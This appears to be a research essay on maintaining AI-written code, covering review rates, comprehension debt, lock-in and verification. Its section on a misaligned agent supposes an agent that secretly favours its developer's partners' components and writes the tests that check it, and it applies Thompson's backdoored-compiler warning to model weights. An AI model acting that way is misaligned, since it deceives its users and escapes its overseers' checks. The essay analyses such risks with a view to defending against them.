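The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times its level. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

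For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. If the shares and the totals start from roughly the same period, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. So people were doing more careful reviewing than before, but many more pull requests went without human review.

This did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-authored change. He and colleagues warn that these metrics miss many defects and don't measure maintainability at all.

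The gains were also smaller in the company's older code. After developers began to use AI, they submitted about 44 percent more pull requests in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the increase was about 12 percent and could have been due to chance. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, which may explain the difference better than age does. Still, companies that hope AI will help mainly with their oldest systems should not expect a 44 percent increase there.

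Reviewers seem no less careful with AI-written code when they do examine it. At this company, AI-authored pull requests took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8 percent more rounds of human review. But He et al. found no such increase in rounds.

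Open-source projects may be less strict. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests made with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. This is worrying because these contributors probably know the code least.

Surveys by companies that sell related products report worse results. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* describes a survey by New Relic, which sells software for monitoring running programs. According to the survey, AI-generated code causes nearly twice as many critical problems as human code, a large majority of organisations had a production failure tied to AI code within six months, and some engineers spend up to a third of their week cleaning up.

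This is weak evidence. The article omits the number of respondents and how New Relic chose them, and New Relic sells monitoring software, so it benefits from the conclusion that everyone needs monitoring. If AI writes most of the code at these organisations, most of them would have had a failure tied to AI code even if it were no worse than other code. The survey also compares critical problems in AI-generated code with those in human code that colleagues had reviewed. Most of the teams often release AI code without checking it line by line, so the missing review may explain the difference.

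### Comprehension debt

*Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) is named for the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any person really understands. Storey calls much the same problem "cognitive debt", but she emphasises what developers no longer know, as with her student team that could not explain its own design. She argues that even if agents write code that is easy to follow, the people in charge may lose track of what the program is supposed to do and how to change it.

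Osmani thinks this debt is harder to notice than ordinary technical debt, because badly organised code slows programmers down every time they work on it, while code that nobody understands can look tidy.

Experienced programmers can also lose track of their own programs. Willison had agents add whole features to some of his projects without reviewing the code. It worked surprisingly well, but he was "getting lost in my own projects". Each new feature became harder to think about, until he could no longer decide with confidence what to do next. Anthropic quotes one of its employees describing days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Both accounts are anecdotes from technically skilled people.

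An experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin gives firmer evidence that people learn less when AI does the work. They had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library and randomly assigned some of them to use AI. According to Osmani, the AI users scored 50 percent on a later quiz and the others scored 67 percent, and the gap was largest on questions about debugging. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that the AI users did not finish significantly faster.

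This result is a difference of 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, though people often describe it as a 17 percent reduction. The effect was moderate to large, at 0.74 standard deviations. If AI had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance in only about one in a hundred such experiments.

Scores seem to have depended heavily on how developers used the AI. Osmani cites scores below 40 percent for those who delegated the coding to it and above 65 percent for those who asked it about concepts. The experiment randomly assigned whether developers used AI, but not how they used it, so those who learned more may have differed in other ways from those who delegated. It also measured what people learned about a new tool in one session, not whether they could still maintain a program they had worked on for years. But the skill that suffered most was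 debugging, which maintainers need when a test fails.

Osmani doesn't think tests can replace this understanding. For example, no one would think to test beforehand whether an item turns completely transparent when a user drags it across the screen. If an agent changes how a program behaves and then updates hundreds of tests to match, the tests will pass whether or not the change was right, so somebody has to know which old behaviours people relied on.

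He is equally doubtful about reviewing only a written specification and trusting an agent to follow it. Two engineers working from the same specification will write programs that differ in many ways users can notice. A specification detailed enough to prevent this would be nearly as long and complicated as the program.

### The case that maintenance is getting easier

AI-written code can also be easier to maintain than the code it replaces. Many people at Anthropic, which makes Claude, think Claude's code was worse than their human colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, and the company expects it to be better within a year. These are opinions from Claude's own developer, but they would fit the results of Borg and colleagues, who found no disadvantage even with older tools.

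Agents can also find faults in human code. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on old code changes and estimated that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Anthropic presents this as evidence that Claude catches mistakes the company's engineers missed. A full test would also count false alarms, because investigating many of them would leave engineers less time to read code.

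Working with agents may also lead teams to write down more of their reasons. Codex can use only the files available to it, so an agreement that engineers reached in a chat is as useless to it as to someone who joins the team three months later. The OpenAI team therefore keeps design documents, plans and records of decisions alongside the code. By contrast, the French tax authority's programmers left no explanation for adding 0.50005 when rounding. Lopopolo warns, however, that a single large instruction file quickly goes out of date, and his team uses another agent to look for documents that no longer match the code.

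Agents can also explain code on request. Borg and colleagues cite a survey of 669 users of IBM's coding assistant, who used the assistant mainly to understand code rather than to write it. A maintainer still has to check important explanations against the code, but that is usually quicker than working without one.

The reading-time figures also make ordinary maintenance look harder than it is, because a programmer doesn't have to read all of Bun to fix one bug. The Zig version had 1,448 files averaging about 370 lines, so a programmer could read one in a little over an hour. It is harder to know which file to read and what else depends on it. Bun's maintainers know this because the translation kept their old structure, and the OpenAI engineers know some of it because they set the rules for the layers. A team that follows StrongDM's rules would have to work it out when something breaks, or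 ask an agent.

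## Does AI-written code create a new kind of dependence?

A company that no longer reads its AI-written code needs a coding agent to change its programs, but not to run them. If the agent became unavailable, the programs would still work, and a person or another agent could take them over. In that respect the company depends less on its agent than a translation service depends on its network's weights. But the agent, itself a network that nobody can read, also decides what to change.

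### Weights and AI-written code compared

| | A network's weights | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Can people read it? | Only small parts, with present methods | Yes |
| Do people read it? | Hardly ever | Some teams read every change, others read none |
| What does a change take? | Examples, computing power, and a round of training and testing | A programmer who understands the relevant part, or a capable agent |
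| Where are the reasons for the design? | In people's records of the data and training | In people's heads, comments, documents and the agent's logs, if anyone keeps them |
| What does leaving cost? | Training or renting another network | Time to learn the code, or another agent, while the code keeps running |

The second row varies most from company to company. *Agentic Programming* (2026), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, distinguishes "vibe coding", in which people forget that the code exists, from agentic programming, in which they often review it in detail. Two companies could therefore own identical code, but only one might be able to change it without an agent.

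In *Knowledge as Code*, Monperrus (2026) compares speech, writing, language model weights and code on thirteen properties that a medium for storing knowledge can have. He credits code with all thirteen, ordinary writing with seven, and the weights with three: they last, people can copy them exactly, and they can express most of what people know.

These scores describe what code makes possible, which can differ greatly from what people do with it. The test for inspection, for example, is whether a reader could find and read a given piece of knowledge, not whether anyone has. Similarly, a machine can check code by running tests, but of the 41 Monperrus projects written entirely by agents, 33 had no tests. These were one researcher's projects, so companies may do better.

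AI-written code may even have an advantage in recording reasons. A programmer who tries something out before writing code usually leaves no record of it, while an agent's log contains every command and its result. Monperrus analysed logs from several coding agents and found that, in one large group of logs, at least 11.6 percent of edits contained a number or name that the agent had first seen when it ran a program in the same session. A maintainer who wondered about such a number could look up the experiment behind it, which nobody can do for the 0.50005 in the French tax program.

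Another 31.4 percent of the edits contained something from files the agent had printed. Monperrus attributes the remaining 57 percent to the agent's training or to other reading during the session. When a value came from training, the log may contain no reason for the choice, and nobody can find the reason by reading the weights.

### Are coding agents just new compilers?

Programmers have relied for decades on machine code that they never read. Haldar argues in *LLMs are compilers* that a language model is another compiler, one that translates English into a programming language. Many programmers resisted the first compilers too, often because they thought their own machine code was more efficient. But Haldar writes that by 1958 a survey found that the Fortran compiler had generated over half of the code running on IBM computers. Dash (2026) adds in *Coding agents as the new compilers* that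 after each such change, usually only a small share of programmers kept working at the lower level. On this view, a company that doesn't read its AI-written code is no more reckless than one that doesn't read its compiled machine code.

Better compilers resolved the old complaint about efficiency, which was a matter of degree. Agents raise a different problem because they have to interpret requests. A programming language defines what each instruction does, so a compiler that changes the meaning has a bug. English requests have no such definition. If someone asks an agent to "correct the foreign-income allowance for married couples", the request doesn't say what should happen to couples who file separately. The agent has to choose, and the code will apply that choice exactly, even if no one wanted it.

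The security company Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) makes this objection but mostly emphasizes determinism, since a compiler gives the same output every time and a language model may not. That seems the less important difference. An agent that always wrote the same program for the same request would still have to guess how to handle couples who file separately, even though it would make the same guess each time.

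One of the article's examples is also weaker than it looks. Three leading models translated a C function into Python. The function adds 1 to a whole number. C doesn't define the result when the number is already the largest its type can hold, whereas Python returns the next number. Trail of Bits counts this as a change of meaning that all three models missed, but the Python function gives the correct result wherever C defines one. The example mainly shows that source code may not record everything its author relied on, which is a problem for any translator.

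The article's other example is more convincing. Vendetect, a Trail of Bits tool for detecting copied code, crashed when a developer ran it. Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself, which can exhaust the available memory in Python, and rewrote the function. This stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced any output. The original function had never called itself more than a few times. The actual cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which a Mac's file system normally treats as the same. The reviewer had written the original function, yet he found Claude's explanation plausible until the tests failed. This is one anecdote, but a compiler would not have made that mistake, because compilers don't decide which part of a program is at fault.

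When programmers stopped reading binaries, they kept reading and correcting the source code. A team that stops reading AI-written code may have nothing comparable to work from, only old requests in old conversations. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) proposes that the team keep and review a precise English specification, and treat the code as something it can regenerate at any time.

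Monperrus tried this with a 926-word specification of a simple coding agent. Claude Code wrote the agent as a single Python file, and the new agent then wrote another working version of itself from the same specification. He checked both versions by hand. An engineer can read 926 words in under five minutes, but large systems need far longer specifications, and Monperrus says it is an open question how well the method scales. The method also worked only with the most capable recent models, so a company that relied on it would still need one of them for every change.

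Regenerating a program can also change behavior that people rely on. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* cites Hyrum's Law, a programmers' rule that once a program has enough users, somebody will depend on everything it observably does, even the order of items in a list. The old code also has a record of surviving tests and real use, which its replacement lacks. If the French tax authority regenerated its program from a specification that said "round to the nearest euro", the unexplained 0.00005 would disappear, and some tax bills might change.

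The outside contractor is a better precedent for AI-written code than the compiler. Companies have long given contractors loose requests and accepted the resulting programs without reading the code. But a contractor employs people who know how the program works and whom the client can call.

### Programs that nobody ever understood

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that this knowledge was the main product of programming and the code only a by-product. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, calls it the programmers' "theory", a word he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have a theory in this sense can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program can:

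- say which part of the outside world each part of the program deals with;
- say why each part is the way it is;
- see how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and so where a change belongs.

Naur argues that nobody can write all of this down, because recognising that two demands are similar, like recognising a face, can't be reduced to rules.

His evidence comes from two cases. In the first, a team wanted to extend another team's compiler to a slightly larger language. The team had the full source code, extensive design notes, and personal advice from the original programmers. Even so, it several times proposed major patches that ignored features the documentation described at length. The original programmers saw the problem at once and suggested simple changes that fitted the existing design. Other people later maintained the new compiler without that advice. After about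 ten years the original structure was still visible, but the many additions had made it ineffective.

The second case was an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. The programmers who had worked on it since the design stage found faults using little more than their own knowledge and the annotated code. Customers' programmers had the documentation too but regularly got stuck.

Naur concludes that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes apparent only when someone asks for a change. He calls reviving a program from its documentation alone "strictly impossible", and generally advises a new team to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

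If an agent wrote a program and no person ever held its theory, the program was never alive in Naur's terms. It might still serve customers well for years, but the company would have trouble when it wanted to add something new and nobody could say whether the design allowed it.

But the agent may have a theory of the program. Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, points out that agents' logs are full of hypotheses about how a program works and attempts to test them, and says that agents sometimes find a bug before he does. *naur vs llms* replies that the agent's theory is an illusion, because a model trained on the results of other people's thinking can't acquire the theory behind them. The dispute matters less for maintenance than it seems, because an agent that changes a program correctly and answers questions about it accurately gives the company most of what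 Naur wanted a theory for.

Goedecke notes, though, that agents have to rebuild their understanding of a program in every session. Naur thought people should usually avoid having to do this, but it is normal for agents. Pan and colleagues' experiment suggests that agents can cope with it in small programs, since they extended working code they had written themselves about as successfully as the developers' code. But the typical program in the experiment was less than a hundredth of the size of Naur's monitoring system.

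Contrary to Naur, Monperrus argues that the theory of a program has to live outside agents' minds, mainly in the code, because agents remember nothing between sessions. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) likewise holds that well-written prose can convey a program's theory. Naur's compiler case counts against both, although an agent can reread all the design notes before every change, which few people would do. Monperrus concedes that goals and reasons can't be executed. They go into comments, and no test will fail when a comment is wrong. Agents may also ignore reasons that nobody has written down. De La Cruz warns that AI-generated code doesn't automatically respect a system's implicit constraints.

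People can also hold the theory of a program without writing its code. Goedecke runs two or three agents at once and compares their work with his own idea of the system. He dismisses about 80 percent of it at a glance, reviews the rest carefully, and uses about half of what he reviews. He understands the code in less detail than if he had typed every line, but programmers never understood every layer beneath their code either. If someone with this kind of understanding approves every change, the program has a living theory in Naur's sense.

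Naur's remedy of rewriting the program is now much easier, because an agent can do it in days. But rewriting gives a theory of the program only to those who do the work. If an agent does it, the company's staff will understand the new program no better than the old one.

### What it costs to stop using an agent

The software consultant James Shore has built a simple model of how maintenance limits a team. In Shore, in *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, every month's worth of code needs 10 days of upkeep in the first year and 5 days in each later year for as long as the code exists. Upkeep means fixing bugs, tidying up and updating outside components, but not adding features. So

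days of upkeep per year = 10 × months of code from the past year + 5 × months of older code

Suppose a team has written 20 months' worth of code, including 6 months' worth in the past year. If each of those 6 months' worth takes 10 days of upkeep a year and each of the older 14 takes 5, upkeep takes 130 days, or half of a 260-day working year. In Shore's spreadsheet, upkeep takes more than half of an ordinary team's time after 31 months, and after ten years the team has about an eighth of its time left for new work.

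Shore then gives the team an agent after three years. The outcome depends on how much upkeep the agent's code needs:

| Effect of the agent | Result |
|---|---|
| Twice the code, each part needing twice the upkeep | Productivity returns to its old level after 5 months, and later stays about 10 percent below that of a team without an agent |
| Twice the code, with normal upkeep | Productivity returns to its old level after 19 months and falls below that of a team without an agent in month 86 |
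| Twice the code, each part needing half the upkeep | The team stays well ahead for as long as it uses the agent |

In the first scenario, maintenance work grows four times as fast, because the team writes twice as much code and each part needs twice as much maintenance. An agent that multiplies output by some factor therefore has to divide the maintenance each part needs by the same factor, or the total will grow faster than before.

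A team that stops using the agent immediately loses the extra speed but keeps all the extra code. If the team in the first scenario stops after five years, its productivity drops by roughly another 10 percent. Shore calls this arrangement "permanent indenture", though his own graph shows the team partly recovering after it leaves. After ten years, it is about 5 percent ahead of the team that stayed and about 5 percent behind one that never had an agent. To benefit from leaving, the company has to get through the less productive years in between.

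Shore's upkeep figures are illustrative guesses of the kind a group of developers might make, and he says the exact numbers don't affect his main point. His only evidence that agents increase upkeep is news reports. Borg and colleagues found no such increase with older tools, and the time saved in their experiment corresponds to about 1.4 times the output rather than twice. Their findings are closest to the second scenario, which is less discouraging than the graph suggests. The team spends more time on upkeep because it has more software, and the model counts the upkeep of the extra features but not their value to customers.

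The model also assumes that people do the upkeep, although Shore mentions that AI could speed up this work too. That would make the agent more useful and harder to give up. If an agent halved the time that upkeep takes, a team could maintain twice as much code in the same 130 days a year. Without the agent, maintaining that code would take all 260 working days, leaving no time for new work.

A team in that position can't easily go back to working by hand, but it could switch to a different agent. So it depends heavily on having a capable agent, but much less on which one.

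### A maintainer that nobody can read

The best reason to call the dependence new is that AI-written code is readable, but a neural network maintains it. A network that detects fractures only analyzes the X-rays people give it, and people decide when to retrain it. A coding agent chooses which files to change and how, and often writes the tests used to check the result. At companies such as StrongDM, no person reviews these choices. Agents have even begun to devise repairs for other neural networks.

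Human maintainers' reasoning is also hard to inspect, but they have different faults, so one programmer may notice what another has missed. If a single model writes the code, the tests and the reviews, the same blind spot may affect all three. An update to that model by its supplier is like replacing all the company's programmers on the same day, because it can change how code is written, tested and reviewed all at once.

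Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave the classic warning about trusting such tools in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He described how someone could alter a compiler so that it secretly weakened a program it compiled, without leaving any sign in the source code of either the program or the compiler. He concluded that no amount of reading source code protects people who use a tool they can't trust, and suggested that it may matter more whether they can trust the people who made it.

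Monperrus applies the warning to coding agents. A hidden fault in a model's weights could spread to every program the model writes. People can't read the weights, just as they can't read a compiler's binary, and an outside company updates both. He recommends keeping to one exact version of the model and logging everything it does.

An agent is easier to check than Thompson's compiler was. The compiler put the fault into a binary, where hardly anyone would look, while an agent produces source code, so a harmful change would be in text that people can read. A team that never reads the code loses this advantage, and a team that has the same model review its own work loses some of it.

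*Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes by thaliaarchi, reports that Thompson confirmed he had tried the altered compiler within his organisation. A colleague noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, and rebuilt it from assembly code, which accidentally removed the alteration. The story is second-hand, but it suggests why an independent way of rebuilding a tool is valuable.

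### If the agent is misaligned

Suppose the agent is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers and users don't intend. It could become hard to remove even if it did nothing to protect its position, because a series of ordinary business decisions might make the company dependent on it.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how such decisions could add up across a whole society without anyone planning it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, and will have less reason to do so as AI takes over that work. Companies that insist on strict human oversight may lose to competitors that don't. A company with enough computing power can copy an AI system, while a person needs years of training. Companies and individuals also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes AI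 more necessary.

A software department could go through the same process on a small scale. At first, people review everything the agent writes. Then the agent produces more changes than they can review, as happened at the company He and colleagues studied. Managers hire fewer junior programmers because they expect to need fewer, and some experienced ones leave. The agent takes over the tests and documentation. Each step saves money, and none looks like a decision to give up control.

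Then the company discovers that, for years, the agent has favoured components from its developer's business partners over better ones. The company can cancel the contract in an afternoon. But the agent made thousands of choices about components, most of them probably sound, and nobody on the staff knows the code well enough to identify the biased ones. The tests won't help much, because the agent wrote them and they check only that the chosen components work.

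Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked. Similarly, the software department would depend as much on a perfectly loyal agent as on a misaligned one. Misalignment matters because it gives the company an urgent reason to remove the agent when removal has become expensive.

There are several reasons to doubt that things would go this far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Competition can also discourage companies from leaving code unread, since a company whose software keeps failing will lose customers too. Programmers who are on call for an application also have a personal interest in understanding its code. *I still care about the code* suggests that programmers imagine being on call and ask themselves whether they would release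 a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines.

A misaligned agent would also need lasting aims. An aim that training built into the weights would be present in every session, but the agent would not remember what it had done in earlier ones. To follow a plan over months, it would need a lasting record, which staff or other models could look for in the project's files. Developers also replace their models often, so the aim would have to appear again in the next model, which could happen if the two shared data and training methods. The same bias recurring across models therefore seems more plausible than a single plan continuing through all of them.

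The company can also ask models from other developers to read the code. Nobody can do this with a network's weights, so it is one of the main advantages of AI-written code. Suppose that two models each miss 10 percent of harmful changes. If their mistakes are independent, both miss

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

or 1 percent of the changes. If they have exactly the same blind spots, both miss 10 percent, and the second reader adds nothing. Models that have learned from much of the same public code probably fall somewhere in between.

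*Maintainability in the age of coding agents* objects that using one agent to review another only shifts the problem, because someone still has to say exactly what the program should do. That is true when the reviewing agent checks whether the program meets the company's needs. But a model that searches for signs of favouritism towards one supplier has a narrower task and needs much less guidance.

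There is little evidence that such entrenchment happens. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and historical parallels, such as states that live on oil revenue and therefore need their citizens' taxes less. Shore calculates lock-in with a spreadsheet. Neither reports a company that tried to remove a coding agent and failed. Researchers have observed some of the early steps, such as a fall in the share of changes that a person reviews, but people still reviewed most changes at He and colleagues' company.

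The US government has long depended on old COBOL systems that hardly anyone can maintain. Such dependence is well documented, and it began before coding agents existed. No one intended it, and the programs had no aims of their own.

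## Can a system that people can read be recovered?

People can sometimes replace an opaque component with readable code, but so far this has worked mostly where the component's job is small and a computer can score the results. AI-written code is already readable but lacks people who understand it. A company can ask a second AI system to explain the code, have people read a short specification instead, or keep some of its programmers in practice. Some of these remedies restore understanding, while others mainly make it easier to change the program or switch maintainers.

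### Finding a rule instead of training a network

A program called Borg assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if half its processors are idle, so poor assignments waste capacity. To find a better way to choose machines, Google DeepMind could have trained a network, but it used AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that searches for better programs (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

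An engineer gives AlphaEvolve a working program, marks the parts it may change, and writes an evaluation function that scores any version. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It picks an earlier version from its database, and a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores, and a language model proposes changes to the code.
3. It applies the changes and runs the evaluation function on the new version.
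4. It stores the new version and its score in the database.

The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, so the search doesn't settle on one idea too early. As in training, many small changes improve a score, but the result is source code.

For Borg, the evaluation function ran each version in a simulator with records of past jobs. The search produced this rule:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

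Here c is the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and m is the same ratio for memory. Borg favors machines with higher scores. Suppose a job would use half the free processor capacity on either of two machines. On the first machine, it would also use half the free memory, so the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On the second, it would use only a tenth of the free memory, so the score is −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5) = −5.8. The rule picks the first machine because the job would leave the second with plenty of free memory but relatively little free processor capacity.

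An engineer can also see that the rule ranks emptier machines higher when the two ratios are equal, but can't tell from the formula why that suits Google's jobs. That information is in the simulator and the old records.

According to Google DeepMind (2025), the rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources and had been in use for more than a year by May 2025. Novikov and colleagues say they preferred this approach to deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a trained network, because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug and predict. These are the company's claims about its own tool, but anyone can check that the rule is readable.

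The new rule replaced an older rule, so this is evidence that a company can avoid an opaque component, but not that it can remove one it already has. The task was also unusually suitable. A simulator could score every attempt, and the rule only ranks the machines left after Borg filters out those that can't run the job, so a bad ranking wastes capacity but can't send a job to a machine that is too small.

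Writing the evaluation function can take the most work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out the goals and constraints that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026, according to Beyer (2026).

*ResearchEVO* (2026), which presents a competing system, calls AlphaEvolve's scheduling result a "black-box" improvement. That description is hard to defend, because the result is a formula with four terms. "Black-box" better describes AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which needs 48 multiplications where the previous best general method needed 49. The method is a set of numerical coefficients. Anyone can check with algebra that they give the right product, but they don't show why 48 multiplications are enough.

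### Extracting a program from a trained network

Other researchers start from a network that already works and try to turn it into code. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Opening the AI black box* for small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update an internal state after each item. Their method, MIPS, first looks for the smallest network that does the task perfectly. It then groups the network's internal states into clusters, records which cluster follows which, and searches for the shortest formula that fits.

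One network learned to add binary numbers. Its internal states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the digit to write down and the digit to carry, which are the same two bits a programmer would use.

MIPS produced a correct Python program for 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers had already left out every task that a network had failed to learn perfectly, so the success rate over all the tasks they tried would be lower. When MIPS works, its program can replace the network completely, so people can again understand and change the software. But the tasks only involve turning one or two short lists of numbers into another list, and programmers could have written most such programs themselves.

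Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, applied a similar idea to language models with up to about 3 billion weights. They studied attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier words a model draws on at each point in a text. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote Python programs to imitate each head from examples of its behaviour, at a total cost of about 150 dollars. Replacing a quarter of the heads with these programs raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by an average of 16 percent at best.

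In the quarter of heads that were replaced, the programs calculate only which tokens each head attends to, and ordinary weights still determine what it passes on. Some of those heads may also have been doing very little. In one of the models, TinyLlama, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs. In the other two, replacing heads did less damage than deleting them at every level tested, so the programs had captured something useful. An engineer would still face a network that does most of its computation with weights.

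For structured data, people can often avoid this problem by using one of the readable models Rudin recommends. But nobody has extracted a readable program that translates between languages as well as a large network does.

### Asking a second AI system

A company that no longer understands its AI-written code can ask another model to explain it. This costs little and makes the company less dependent on the agent that wrote the code, but it restores understanding only if the explanation is right.

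Adriano (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, had three inexpensive models explain real bugs using 93 different combinations of code, tests and error messages. The explanations were better when the models had specific evidence about the failure, and tended to be vague when the models had too much material. A maintainer should therefore learn more by asking why one test fails than by asking how the whole program works.

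A clear explanation can still point to the wrong part of the program, as Claude's did when Trail of Bits' copy detector crashed. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes a test that gives a model a program with a known bug and checks whether its explanation names that bug and its symptoms. This is stricter than checking whether the model calls the program faulty, and more useful to a maintainer, who needs to know what to change. However, another language model compares the explanation with the known bug.

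Maintainers usually don't know the right answer in advance. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) proposes a check for that situation. The check alters the faulty program, asks the model to explain how to fix the altered version, and then asks it whether that explanation also applies to the original. The explanation should still apply if the alteration only renamed variables in the tax program, but not if the altered program has a different bug. An inconsistent model would fail this check, but a model that made the same mistake every time could pass, because it judges its own explanations.

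Asking a different company's model would help more if models made their mistakes independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on legal questions and found that those that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. Neither study tested explanations of code, which can be wrong in many more ways, so models may make the same mistake less often there.

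A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two models each explain a bug wrongly 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, an explanation they agree on is wrong at most

0.04 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 6 percent

of the time. Now suppose that whenever one is wrong, the other makes the same mistake 70 percent of the time and is otherwise right. They are then both right in 74 percent of cases and share a mistake in 14 percent, so an explanation they agree on is wrong

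0.14 / (0.74 + 0.14) ≈ 16 percent

of the time. The second opinion has barely helped.

Running the program is a better way to check a model's explanation. If a model says that a function crashes because it calls itself too often, a programmer can run it and count the calls. With Trail of Bits' tool, the programmer would have found only a few calls and rejected the explanation before anyone rewrote the function.

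A second system can also rewrite the code, as Claude did with Bun. A rewrite may make later changes easier if the new code is simpler or in a language the staff know, but it doesn't by itself restore their understanding of the code.

### Reading a specification instead of the code

A specification says what a program must do without saying how. For a program that sorts whole numbers, two lines are enough in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

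```
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

Here a is the original list and b is the result. The first line means that no number in b is larger than a later one, and the second means that b contains the same numbers as a, each the same number of times. If a proof shows that the sorting program satisfies both lines for every possible list, anyone who has read the two lines knows what the program will return, however long and complicated it is. People don't have to read the proof either, because the verifier checks it, but they do have to trust the verifier, much as they trust a compiler.

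People who read the specification can again understand what the program does, though not how it does it. A proof is even more useful when the program changes. An agent can rewrite the sorting program completely, and the verifier will reject the new version unless it can prove that it meets both lines of the specification. The company can also switch agents freely, because it doesn't have to trust the one that wrote the code.

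Everything the specification leaves out can still change. These two lines allow a program that takes a week to sort a thousand numbers. A similar specification for sorting customers by age would not define the order of two customers of the same age, so Hyrum's Law still applies.

AI systems are getting better at writing code with proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models ready-made specifications, and the models produced verified programs for 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, and 27 percent in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use for proofs. The tasks differed between languages, so the figures don't rank the languages exactly. Bursuc and colleagues also report that success at an easier job, completing proofs for existing Dafny programs, rose from 68 to 96 percent in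 a year. The 96 percent figure combines all the models, and the best single model reached about 89 percent, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

Such figures go out of date quickly. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (October 2026) recounts a test of ten leading models on VeriContest, a set of Rust problems published in May 2026. The reported success rate for writing a proof on the first attempt was 13.95 percent.

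Most of these tasks involve a single function. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 multi-module projects based on real software. The agents had to write all the code and prove that it met all 2,705 specifications. The best agent completed 27 projects, and 10 were not completed by any agent. On the harder projects, agents rewrote one part of the code in ways that broke proofs elsewhere. Maintainers would face the same problem, because they would have to repair a verified program's proofs whenever a change broke them.

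Sorting also has a shorter specification than most programs do. Osmani objects that a full specification can be nearly as long as the program, and this applies to the French tax program, whose specification would have to contain the tax rules themselves. A proof would help there mainly if someone wanted to replace the existing code with faster code.

### When the specification is wrong

If someone forgets the second line of the sorting specification, the verifier accepts a program that always returns an empty list. One specification in Vero has a similar gap. It requires a new bank account to have a balance of zero, but a program that also emptied every other account would satisfy it, so another specification has to forbid that.

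Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show in *Verified but Vacuous* that a high verification rate can be misleading. They ran an existing method with Claude Opus 4.7 on short programming tasks, and the verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no "ensures" line, so the verifier had checked such things as whether they would finish running, not whether their answers were right. Only 1.9 percent referred to a separate specification. Vempaty and colleagues blame the use of a single verification figure rather than the method, which didn't ask for "ensures" lines. Their own system requires every program to refer to a specification, but 11 to 15 percent of the verified programs failed hidden tests.

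AI systems can write the specification too, but then a person has to check it carefully. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a function that should swap lowercase and uppercase letters. The AI-written specification covered only lowercase letters and required only that the result be some uppercase letter, so a function that turned "a" into "Q" would have satisfied it.

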